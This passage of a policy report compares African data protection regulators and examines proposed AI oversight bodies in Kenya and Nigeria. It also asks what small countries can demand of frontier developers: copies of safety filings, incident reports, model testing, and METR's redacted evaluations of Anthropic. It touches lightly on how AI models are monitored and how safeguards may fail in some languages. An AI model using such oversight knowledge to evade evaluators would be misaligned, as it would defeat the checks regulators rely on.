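Among the four countries, a regulator's budget is a poor guide to how many orders it issues. Kenya's office and South Africa's regulator have similar total budgets per person, and Kenya's spends about a quarter as much on pay, yet it issues far more notices. This is partly because South Africa's regulator also enforces the access-to-information law. Complaints about marketing messages, which are common in Kenya, also cost less to decide than cases about security failures in government departments.

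Changes over time within one country are more informative, because the courts and the law stay much the same. *Low funding, enforcement impeding Kenya's data control* (Lawi, 2024) reports that the Kenyan office received only 270 million shillings, about 2.1 million dollars, in 2022/23. That year it imposed the maximum penalty on both Oppo and Regus. The next year its treasury grant was more than three times as large. In 2024/25 it issued seven penalty notices, if the text of its annual report is right. More money may well have helped it handle more cases, but it was willing to use its strongest power before its funding rose.

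Abdulrauf notes that South Africa's regulator had a budget of just R27 million in 2018/19. By 2024/25 its budget was about four times as large, and its enforcement had grown too. But organisations did not have to comply with the main data protection rules until mid-2021, so the regulator's usable powers also increased during this period, and we can't separate their effect on enforcement from that of the larger budget.

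Staff numbers are even less useful for prediction, because Kenya's is the only workforce of the four that we can estimate. The data protection office in Mauritius has reported that a severe staff shortage was harming its services, and that the situation worsened in 2019 when two people left for better jobs. This is good evidence that each departure affects a very small office, although an authority that wants a larger budget also has a reason to stress its shortages. The biggest gap is the missing accounts for Ghana, because its authority has the weakest record and a lack of money there would matter most to the argument.

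### Could something else explain the differences?

Four countries are too few to show which feature of a design matters most. The table of designs has eight rows, so many combinations of features would fit the results equally well. The four cases can still disprove a general rule, because that takes only one exception.

The age of a law does not alone explain the strength of its authority, since Ghana's law is the oldest of the four but its authority is not the strongest. Age is also hard to measure. South Africa's Act dates from 2013, but the government brought it into force in stages from April 2014, according to Politicsweb's *Presidency on commencement of certain sections of the Protection of Personal Information Act* (2020). When a law was written may matter more than how long it has been in force. The laws of 2012 and 2013 tie fines to criminal offences, while those of 2019 and 2023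 let the authority fine an ordinary breach directly.

South Africa has by far the highest income per person of the four countries, which may help explain why its regulator can afford years of litigation. Income does not explain the other differences between the regulators. Ghana and Kenya are far closer to each other in income per person than either is to South Africa, yet their regulators' records are very different. Nigeria is poorer per person than Ghana, but its commission has imposed much larger fines.

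**Courts.** Kenya has busy courts that take data protection seriously. The Laws of Kenya website lists 143 judgments that cite the Data Protection Act, although some, including the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2022 presidential election, mention it only in passing. Courts explain part of Kenya's record on the state and on foreign companies, because judges stopped the Huduma Card and ordered the deletion of Worldcoin's scans. They explain less of its record on domestic firms, since a judge usually sees those cases only after the data protection office has ruled. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. In Ghana that is the prosecutor, and very few data protection prosecutions have reached a verdict.

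**Civil society** may be the strongest rival explanation for Kenya. Opposition to Huduma Namba, the government's registration of the population, helped speed up the data protection law, according to the Ministry of Sports and Heritage's *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*. Katiba Institute later won the two most important cases. The same public concern could have produced both a good law and good results, so copying the law alone might not be enough. But campaigning can't explain the hundreds of rulings on spam and stolen photographs, most of which began with one person's complaint. South Africa also has capable rights groups, yet we know of no similar lawsuit there against WhatsApp.

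The Future of Privacy Forum's *African DPAs Strategies Report* (2022) cites a lack of political will, competing priorities and a shortage of money as reasons why some African countries had data protection laws but no working authority. Political will is hard to test as an explanation because people tend to infer it from the results. For example, it would be circular to say that Ghana enforced little because its leaders did not care, if the only evidence that they did not care is that Ghana enforced little.

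Better evidence would come from decisions politicians make before any case begins, such as how quickly they fill vacancies and release money. The governments with the better records do not stand out on these measures. Kenya let its commissioner's term end before a successor took office, and South Africa's regulator ran for a time with three of its five members.

### Is the main constraint money or willingness?

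Several sources blame a lack of money for the authorities' problems. Lawi reported that the Kenya Institute for Public Policy Research and Analysis, a public advisory body, found that the country's data protection office received much less money than its counterparts elsewhere. South Africa's Information Regulator blames its staff losses on private-sector pay. Juma and Faturoti argue that early shortages in Kenya encouraged some organisations to break the law because they expected little enforcement. Fines brought in less than a thousandth of the Kenyan office's budget in 2024/25, although Juma and Faturoti think fines contribute significantly to the authorities' funding.

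The other side argues that governments do not want strong regulators. Abdulrauf writes that African politicians generally distrust independent bodies because they fear that such a body might one day turn against them. He bases this on the experience of electoral and anti-corruption commissions, but admits that firm empirical evidence is lacking. Paradigm Initiative blamed both causes in a report written before Nigeria had its Act, finding that most African authorities had been "technically subdued by their appointors" or held back by poor infrastructure, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*.

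One way to tell the two apart is to look at actions that cost little. An authority short of money may be unable to sue WhatsApp, but it should still be able to send a letter. Kenya's office could announce whether the e-Citizen platform is registered, and Nigeria's commission could publish how its investigations ended. If an authority does not take such steps, especially when the state is involved, a larger budget is unlikely to change much. However, it may have acted in private or had legal doubts that we do not know about.

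More money for lawyers and investigators would probably do more good in South Africa than in the other three countries, provided that the regulator tested its evidence before going to court. The regulator has shown that it will confront ministries, but it warns in its plan that it may be unable to afford to bring or defend cases. In Ghana, extra money would pay for inspectors and regional offices, but the commission would still need a prosecutor and a judge for every fine.

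## What AI oversight bodies are being set up outside the major powers?

Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would give them an AI regulator, but neither is known to have become law by early December 2026. Kenya's bill would create a new AI commissioner, and a Senate committee has advised the Senate to drop it. Nigeria's bill would make the government's information technology agency responsible for regulating AI. Both designs repeat weaknesses that have hurt the two countries' data protection authorities. The comparison leaves out Ghana and South Africa because the sources used here don't establish how far their AI plans have got.

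The first column of the table comes from the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), a summary prepared for senators. The second covers a rival plan from Kenya's ICT ministry, as reported by the business site Khusoko. The third relies mostly on Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. A dash means these sources don't give the detail.

| | Kenya's AI bill | Kenya's draft AI policy | Nigeria's digital economy bill |
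|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known status | Committee advised against it, December 2026 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Third reading in July 2026, according to a senator |
| Form of the body | New independent office under one commissioner | Council with a coordinating office | Existing IT agency |
| Who appoints the head | President, with Parliament's approval | – | – |
| Funding | National Assembly, gifts and other income | New funding mechanisms, unspecified | – |
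| Planned posts | No number given | – | – |
| Largest fine | KSh 5 million ($39,000), imposed by a court | – | 10 million naira ($7,000) or 2% of Nigerian revenue |
| Companies abroad | Unclear | Covered if their systems or outputs are used in Kenya | Covered if they serve Nigeria |

### Kenya's AI commissioner

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading in April 2026. The Senate's technology committee rejected it in October. According to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), the committee thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that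 the Senate not proceed with the bill. The bill may still be formally before the Senate, since Mzalendo's bill tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, lists it at the second reading stage with no recorded vote. It is unlikely to pass as it stands, but its sponsor or the ministry could reuse much of it.

The appointment procedure closely follows the one for the data commissioner. The Public Service Commission advertises the post, interviews candidates in public and sends three names to the president, who picks one for Parliament to approve. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) considers this more transparent than many recent Kenyan appointments and thinks the office would have "genuine insulation from political interference".

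That seems too generous. The president could dismiss the AI commissioner on the ICT minister's recommendation, although only on fixed grounds such as incompetence or gross misconduct. As with the data commissioner, parliament would vote on the appointment but not on a dismissal. The data commissioner serves a single six-year term, but the AI commissioner would serve five years and could be reappointed once. The AI commissioner would be weaker in this respect, with a reason to avoid upsetting the president in the fourth and fifth years.

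The bill also makes gaps between commissioners more likely. The Public Service Commission would start recruiting when a vacancy arises. It would have seven days to advertise and 21 to choose its candidates, but the digest mentions no deadline for the president or Parliament. In its clause-by-clause comments, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, the law firm Oraro suggests providing for an acting commissioner. This is a good suggestion, given the recent gap at Kenya's data protection office. The bill could also require recruitment to begin six months before a commissioner's five-year term ends, since that date is known in advance.

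### A long list of duties and no sure money

The commissioner's office would assess the risks of AI systems, audit them before and after release, keep a public register of the high-risk ones, investigate complaints, supervise trials of new products and run nationwide literacy programmes. Latif calls the funding for this "entirely inadequate" because the office would depend on donations and whatever the National Assembly allocates.

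Kenya's national AI strategy needs an estimated 152 billion shillings (about 1.2 billion dollars) over five years, but the 2026/27 budget allocates nothing specifically to it, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). The strategy covers infrastructure and research as well as governance, so its cost doesn't indicate how large the regulator's budget would be. But spread evenly over the five years, that cost is about 35 times the data protection office's annual budget, and a new regulator would have to compete with the strategy for money.

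The literacy programmes could use up much of any funding the AI office received. Publicity already takes a large share of the data protection office's budget, and an AI office with a legal duty to reach schools and every county would find it hard to spend less on outreach.

The funding clause lets the office accept "any grants, gifts, donations, or other endowments" and does not bar gifts from AI developers. Nigeria's data protection commission has already run training with Meta after settling a case against the company. Banning gifts from companies the office regulates would cost almost nothing, because the office has no such income yet.

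The bill does not specify how many posts the office would have. The commissioner could appoint deputies and other staff after consulting the bodies that oversee public appointments and public pay, and the pay body would advise on every salary. This would tie the office to the pay scales that have made it hard for the data protection office to keep staff.

### What the commissioner could do to an offender

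Most penalties in the bill would require a criminal conviction. Deploying a high-risk system without assessing its risks could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Ngugi also reports fines set as a percentage of turnover and a separate AI Authority to run trials, but neither appears in the digest.

The office could impose administrative fines itself, but only "as prescribed by regulations" that the minister would make. Until the minister made them, the commissioner would be in much the same position as Ghana's data protection commission.

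A company with something serious to hide would risk a lighter penalty by refusing to cooperate than by handing over the evidence. Obstructing the office, giving it false information or failing to file a required report carries a maximum of one million shillings ($7,750) and six months in prison. Deploying an unassessed high-risk system carries up to five times the fine and four times the prison term. A regulator with few technical staff depends on the facts that companies give it, so obstruction should carry at least as heavy a penalty as the breach it could conceal.

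Latif's most useful criticism is that the bill gives people no claim for damages. If a model marked a Nairobi resident as a bad credit risk because of her postal address, she could demand an explanation and a human review, but not compensation. An AI office that offered only an explanation would probably receive far fewer complaints than Kenya's data protection office, which can award money. The digest also leaves the procedure for investigations and appeals to regulations, although most of the data protection office's known court defeats were over procedure.

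The provisions on the state's use of AI look better. Every public body using AI would have to comply, the commissioner would review risk assessments for public systems, and the register would include high-risk systems used by county governments. Latif objects that agencies would not have to publish lists of the AI they use, so the commissioner would first have to find the systems herself. She would also be investigating a government whose minister could recommend her dismissal.

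### Would the bill reach a developer abroad?

Latif argues that the bill would not, and considers this its biggest gap. She describes a hospital in Kenya using a diagnostic tool. An American company trained the model, a Dutch company hosts it, and a Kenyan firm connects it to the hospital. If an error by the model injures a patient, the bill would hold the Kenyan firm answerable but not the American developer, which chose the training data and knows the most about the model's faults.

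The Kenyan bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and it does not require the provider to have an office in Kenya. A foreign company that sells its chatbot directly to Kenyans might well be a provider, though a court would have to decide. A company whose model is built into someone else's product, where users don't see it, has a much better argument that the bill does not apply to it. Kenya's Data Protection Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering foreign companies.

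This gap makes the committee's complaint about local developers more persuasive. Many Kenyan start-ups adapt models built by others. They would have to document and explain systems whose inner workings they can't inspect, while the original developer, who is best able to explain the model, would have no obligations. A fine of five million shillings could close some of these start-ups.

### The ministry's rival plan

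While senators considered the bill, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy was writing its own policy through a committee of government and outside members. The ministry's *Call for Comments* (2026) presents the policy as a "coherent national framework" that will also strengthen the country's "strategic autonomy". A new council would set the direction, and an office would coordinate the work and provide technical support. Ministries, counties and existing regulators would then apply the policy within their own mandates. Khusoko's account does not cover who would choose the council's members or whether anyone could overrule the council.

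The policy reaches much further abroad than the bill. It would cover foreign providers whose systems people use in Kenya, or whose outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. Issaias and Khaoma note in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that it would apply whether or not a company meant to serve the Kenyan market. Read literally, it would cover almost every AI service on the internet. No small office could supervise them all, and a company in breach could fairly object to being singled out. A threshold based on the number of Kenyan users would give the office a manageable list.

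Another part of the policy suits a small regulator better. Kenya could accept a company's compliance with substantially equivalent foreign rules, which would let it rely on tests and documents that richer regulators have already demanded. The minister would decide which foreign rules qualify, but the criteria don't exist yet. Recognition could exempt a developer from most Kenyan supervision, so companies would have good reason to lobby for it. It would be safer for an independent regulator to make the decision, or at least for the minister to have to publish reasons.

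The policy would allow two years for retrospective risk assessments of systems already in use, and three years for high-risk ones. The extra year may reflect the extra work, but it would leave the most dangerous systems unassessed for the longest. The policy also plans for incident reporting, so the government would learn of failures the public had not noticed. The policy is not binding, and enforcing it would require legislation.

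If the Senate accepts the committee's advice, the council may become the main proposal. It would cost less than a new regulator, since existing bodies would handle enforcement. But a coordinating council cannot itself investigate a developer, and when a model is used in every sector, each sector's regulator could reasonably assume that another body was responsible for it.

### Nigeria's IT agency

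Nigeria has been drafting AI laws since 2021. Parliament combined several earlier bills in December 2024, and a 2025 bill would set up a separate National AI Commission. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has made more progress. Much of it concerns electronic signatures and paperless government, but it also covers AI, and it would put the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) in charge.

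Official statements about the bill's progress have been unreliable. In November 2025, the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) reported that the bill was expected to go to the president that week. Months later, it had not passed beyond its first reading in the House of Representatives, according to Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as 'historic opportunity'*. In July 2026, Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, said that the bill was at third reading and would become law within weeks (THISDAY, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026). Idowu's *NITDA calls for unified regulatory framework to boost tech Investment in Africa* (2026) reported that the agency was still calling for a unified regulatory framework in September. There is no report of the president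 signing the bill.

The agency would have stronger formal powers than Kenya's commissioner. It could audit companies, order them to correct faults and suspend an AI system that posed an imminent risk. Its fines would not depend on a prosecutor. Salisu says the bill covers service providers established outside Nigeria; the Kenyan text is unclear about whether it covers foreign providers.

The fines may still be small for the companies that matter most, because they are a percentage of revenue in Nigeria. A developer whose Nigerian users mostly use a free service, or pay a subsidiary elsewhere, may have little revenue to report there. At 2 per cent, a developer with a billion naira in Nigerian revenue would be fined 20 million naira, or about $14,000. The power to suspend a system would be a more serious threat, but Meta's warning that it might shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria suggests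 that this power would be hard to use against a popular service.

The agency could also accredit private AI auditors. If companies chose and paid these auditors, the conflict of interest in Nigeria's data protection audits would recur. AI audits would be harder to check, because an auditor can copy the previous year's privacy review but must test a new model from scratch. The law could require the agency to assign the auditor and charge the company, so that the auditor would not depend on the company for next year's work.

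Another difficulty is that the IT agency both promotes and regulates AI. It drives the national AI strategy with the communications ministry, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026). If the agency suspended a system that a ministry had adopted under that strategy, it would be admitting that its own programme had gone wrong. The data protection commission would be involved in AI, but Adaramola expects the IT agency to lead. She mentions no role for the consumer protection agency, which has the best record of any Nigerian body against a foreign technology company.

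A second bill, the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill of 2025, would make foreign companies store Nigerians' data in the country and get the IT agency's approval for every transfer abroad. Companies that train AI models on Nigerian data would have to pay 2 per cent of their Nigerian revenue into a development fund and do at least 30 per cent of the related research in Nigeria. Adaramola points out that the existing Data Protection Act allows transfers without prior approval if there are proper safeguards. The bill would write into law the demand that the data protection commission gave up in its settlement with Meta.

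Meanwhile, AI is in wide use with few checks. Nigerian banks don't have to test fraud-detection models against local patterns before using them. allAfrica's article describes a mother of three who could not buy food after a model wrongly froze her account for two or three days. The article also cites research linking AI diagnostic errors to 186 preventable deaths. The diagnostic tools had been registered as "wellness" apps instead of medical devices, so a medicines regulator might have caught them by enforcing its existing rules, without a new AI law.

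### South Korea's ministry-led system

South Korea's AI law came into force in January 2026 and did not create a separate regulator. The prime minister's office coordinates the work and the science ministry leads it, according to Latif. The law imposes disclosure and accountability duties on operators of "high-impact" services, those that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, including foreign operators with Korean users. It also sets standards for training data, whereas Kenya's bill would only require providers to keep records of their training data.

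Like Nigeria's design, the Korean one gives AI oversight to a part of government that also promotes the industry. It had been in force for less than a year by December 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how it treats foreign developers. Korea is also a much richer country with AI companies of its own. Kenya could easily copy Korea's rule on foreign operators, but putting a ministry in charge as Korea does would make sense only if Kenya's ministry had similar expertise.

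The European Union's AI Act goes further up the supply chain by placing duties directly on companies that build general-purpose models, including extra testing for the most powerful ones. It also gives the EU's AI Office a role alongside national regulators, so a small member state doesn't have to supervise a frontier developer alone. Kenya and Nigeria have no such partner, though they could use the documents that the EU requires developers to publish.

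### A new agency or a larger data protection authority?

CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's evolving AI governance ecosystem* raises the question of whether Kenya's AI office could sit inside the existing data protection office. One reason to combine them is cost. Most of the South African regulator's budget goes on services shared by its work under two laws, whereas two separate agencies would each have to pay for an accounts department, a computer system, lawyers and a head. Not all of that spending would double, but a new AI agency could easily use most of a small budget on overheads before examining any models.

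New agencies also take a long time to start, as the data protection authorities in Ghana and South Africa did. An AI agency that took three years to open would oversee very different models from those its founders had in mind. An existing authority already has investigators, forms and some court rulings on its powers.

Overlap is another argument for extension. A lender may use a borrower's data unlawfully and also score her with a biased model, and she should not have to work out which office handles each part of her complaint. Kenya's bill would give the data protection office a seat on an advisory committee and let the AI commissioner delegate powers to other regulators. Latif finds no procedure in the bill for settling disputes between the commissioner and other bodies, such as the central bank. The Mwanaspoti opinion piece *Why proposed law on AI is counterproductive* criticises the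 bill for adding a layer to an "already overburdened" system.

The case for a separate body starts from the limits of data protection law. Nigeria's Act governs what happens to data, "not what complex AI systems do with it", according to an opinion article carried by allAfrica, though the Act does let people object to automated decisions. A model that helps someone write malicious software may involve no misuse of personal data, in which case a data protection authority would have no legal basis for acting. Extending the authority's role to AI would therefore mean giving it new powers.

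Workload is a stronger objection. Kenya's data protection office has a legal deadline for every complaint. A model evaluation would have no complainant waiting for the result, and no court would void it for being late. In a busy month, managers would sensibly move the AI staff onto complaints, and the AI work could shrink to almost nothing. A separate agency could protect that work, but a dedicated budget and a deputy commissioner whose staff the rest of the office could not borrow could also protect it, at much lower cost.

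A merged body would also concentrate risk, because a government that left the commissioner's post empty or appointed someone compliant would weaken data protection and AI oversight together. Having two agencies reduces that risk somewhat, but less so when the same president appoints both heads and the same minister can recommend dismissing both.

On balance, Kenya has the better case for extending its data protection office's role to cover AI, because the office already has a working complaints system and regularly issues decisions. The same choice would be a mistake in Ghana until its data protection commission can impose fines. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority, which fined a state body within months of giving it a directive, might be a better host, although checking licences is very different from testing AI models. Nigeria could leave technical standards to its IT agency and give enforcement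 against foreign developers to its consumer agency, which has already defended a large penalty before a tribunal.

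## What can a small country require of a frontier developer?

A small country can reasonably require frontier developers to send it copies of the safety documents and incident reports they already prepare for other governments. It can also test most released models without special permission. It can't count on testing a model before release, because that depends on the developer and, as Britain found in 2026, on the developer's own government. It can put the most pressure on developers by setting conditions on what its ministries and licensed industries may use.

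| Task | Legal power needed | Whose cooperation it needs | Existing law to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining documents | A duty that covers foreign developers, with protection for secrets | The developer's, or that of a regulator that already has the documents | The EU can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them |
| Receiving incident reports | A definition of an incident, a deadline and a penalty | The developer's, since outsiders may never notice the incident | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
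| Testing models | None for most released models; a right of access for unreleased ones | For unreleased models, the developer's and possibly its government's | The EU can demand access, including to source code |
| Restricting use | Authority over public buyers, licences, payments or networks | That of ministries, banks and telecoms companies | The EU can restrict a model's access to its market |

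The European Union has the broadest powers of the three. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from a developer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the documents are not enough, or the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for the source code or for access through an API, a connection that lets software use the model directly, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A draft of the procedural rules also listed the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

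The testing power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Even 15 million euros is roughly 400 times the largest fine in Kenya's AI bill.

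Ghana or Kenya could quickly copy the EU's wording into a bill, but a developer would risk far less by defying Ghana than by defying the EU, where it could lose a market of about 450 million mostly wealthy people. The EU has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how developers respond to them.

### Copies of what developers file elsewhere

California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anyone, including an agency in Accra, can download the frameworks already published for free.

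A small country could require developers to give it copies of the unpublished safety documents they file with foreign regulators. For example, any developer with more than 100,000 users in the country would have to send the national agency each document within two days of filing it abroad. The developer would have little reason to object to the burden, since it would have nothing new to write. The agency would not have to design its own forms, and it would receive material that a better-staffed regulator had already thought worth requiring.

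Confidentiality rules make it harder to get the same documents from the foreign regulators. The EU can share confidential information with a regulator elsewhere only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. California's incident law, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so a Kenyan official couldn't get them with a records request.

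These rules bind the authorities that hold the documents, but they don't generally stop a developer from sending its own report to a regulator in Nairobi. Requiring the developer to send the report is therefore more promising than asking the authorities in Brussels or Sacramento for it. The developer could still object that the report contains trade secrets, or that its own government forbids the transfer.

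A developer could also worry about the receiving country's laws. A rival company might use South Africa's access-to-information law to get the developer's filings, so a copying rule would need an exemption like California's. The exemption should cover the secret itself but let the agency reveal that a report exists. Otherwise the public could not tell whether the rule was working.

An agency also needs secure computers to keep a promise of secrecy. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. South Africa's regulator lost its email when ransomware hit the justice department, so developers have some reason to be nervous. An agency could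 read the most sensitive papers on the developer's system and keep no copy.

### Incident reports

California's law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March 2027, its report would be due in New York by about 4 March and in California by 16 March. If Kenya required developers to send it a copy within two days of reporting elsewhere, it could have the New York report by 6 March.

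Without such a rule, Kenyan authorities might not learn of an incident at all. California's reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models and isn't limited to incidents in the state. A developer might therefore have to report an incident in Nairobi to California authorities but not to Kenyan ones, unless it also involved personal data.

The copies would be short, because California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This is enough to warn a central bank that a model has helped someone break into banks, but probably not enough for the central bank to defend itself. The small country's law should let its agency ask follow-up questions and set a deadline for the answers.

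California will also give its legislature a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires anonymised totals, so the summary may show which kinds of incident are common but not which product a Kenyan hospital should stop using.

Reporting laws do not reveal incidents that the developer fails to notice or decides not to report. An agency could compare the copies of incident reports it gets with complaints from its own residents, as Kenya's data protection office can do with lenders. This will be much harder when the incident happened inside the developer's offices.

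### Testing before and after release

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet it has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. A US official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Earlier that year, the US government had reportedly blocked Anthropic from releasing its then-latest models to any foreign national.

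Britain got its access back in October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). On 3 December the government told Parliament that the institute was still testing leading models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

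If Kenya or Ghana required pre-release access by law, an American developer might have to break either that law or US rules, and it would almost certainly follow the US rules. The small country could still include the requirement in its law in case relations improve, but it should not design its agency around tests it may never get to run.

Testing after release is much more practical. The agency can pay for an ordinary account, or download the model if the developer has published its weights. It can then look for faults that richer countries are less likely to test for, such as dangerous medical advice in Hausa or a safeguard that fails in Swahili. These tests come too late to stop a release, but they can help a health ministry decide whether to buy the product.

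Even here, the agency would need some protection, because a developer's software may flag attempts to get dangerous answers as misuse and close the account. The law could require developers to give the agency a test account and bar them from closing it because of what the tests find. This is a smaller demand than access to source code, and a company that advertises its commitment to safety would find it awkward to refuse.

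Developers choose whom to trust with deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models and independence from the company among its requirements. A government agency that takes no money from developers could show its independence fairly easily, but a new agency would have trouble proving its expertise.

### What an invited evaluator could not publish

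In August 2026 METR began studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. A small agency could find that much staff time, though it might not have the expertise.

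METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, along with details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers.

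METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any agency that negotiates access should insist on the same right. Such disclosures reveal no secrets and let readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

A published document can also leave out what an evaluator most needs. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the August 2026 report and a lot of other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An agency with only the public version would have struggled to reach that view. A copying rule should therefore cover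 the fullest version that any regulator receives.

METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A statutory right of access would reduce both problems if the agency could enforce it.

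A House of Commons committee has since tried to see the missing evidence. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Oxford Law Blogs (2025) had criticised the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish between publication and confidential disclosure.

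Byrne is right about the principle, but a letter from Ghana's commission would be even easier to refuse. A small agency may get more answers that it can publish if it asks about failures and safeguards and leaves training methods alone. An earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concerned the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The later exercise concerned the speed of the companies' research, which competitors would want to know.

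### Where the leverage comes from

A government can refuse to buy from a foreign company even when it has no jurisdiction over that company. A ministry's contract could require the developer to send copies and incident reports, keep a representative in the country who can accept legal papers, and let the ministry stop using the model without a penalty. The ministry could also hold back part of the payment until the developer complied, so it wouldn't have to collect a fine from a company in California.

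This works only if ministries use proper contracts. Kenya's Auditor-General found no written contract with the organisation that processes data for e-Citizen, and civil servants can use free chatbots without any contract. Many ministries will also buy AI through a local reseller that doesn't have the required documents, so the reseller would need to get the developer's commitment to supply them before it could bid.

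The same idea can be applied through licensed industries. Ghana's securities regulator has made data protection registration a condition of a stockbroker's licence. A central bank could similarly let banks use only models whose developers follow the copying rule. The developer would then have to choose between sending some documents and losing every bank in the country as a customer. But if the developer left, local banks would be harmed, and they might have to use worse models.

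Blocking payments or websites is much cruder. A central bank could order banks and mobile money companies to stop processing payments to a developer, but this would not affect people who use a free version. A telecoms regulator could order networks to block the service, but determined users would get round the block, while students and small businesses would lose a useful tool. A government could also use this power against services that criticise it. These measures would be easier to defend if they required a court order and evidence of serious danger.

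Low local sales limit what a country can require, because a developer that earns little in Ghana, for example, can leave without losing much revenue. It can also threaten to leave, as Meta did in Nigeria. A developer with no local office may also be harder to sue than Worldcoin's developer was. A condition in a public contract is safer for the government than a nationwide order, because if the company refuses, the country loses only that contract and the public keeps the service.

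Most of these measures do not work on downloadable models, because anyone can run a copy without an account or a payment. The agency would instead have to regulate the hospital or lender that uses the model. Keeping a dangerous model out of Kenya also would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it to attack a Kenyan bank, so early warning is more useful than a ban against that kind of risk.

Several countries acting together would be harder for a developer to ignore. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have about 340 million people, roughly three-quarters of the EU's population, though much less money to spend. The African Union could in theory negotiate for the whole continent, but most of its members had not ratified even its data protection convention by 2024. Three or four regulators could move faster, without a treaty, by adopting the same copying rule and form. They could also seek a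 joint confidentiality arrangement with the EU. A developer might still try to settle with one of them on easy terms, so they should agree beforehand to publish any settlement.

### What Kenya gets from the international network

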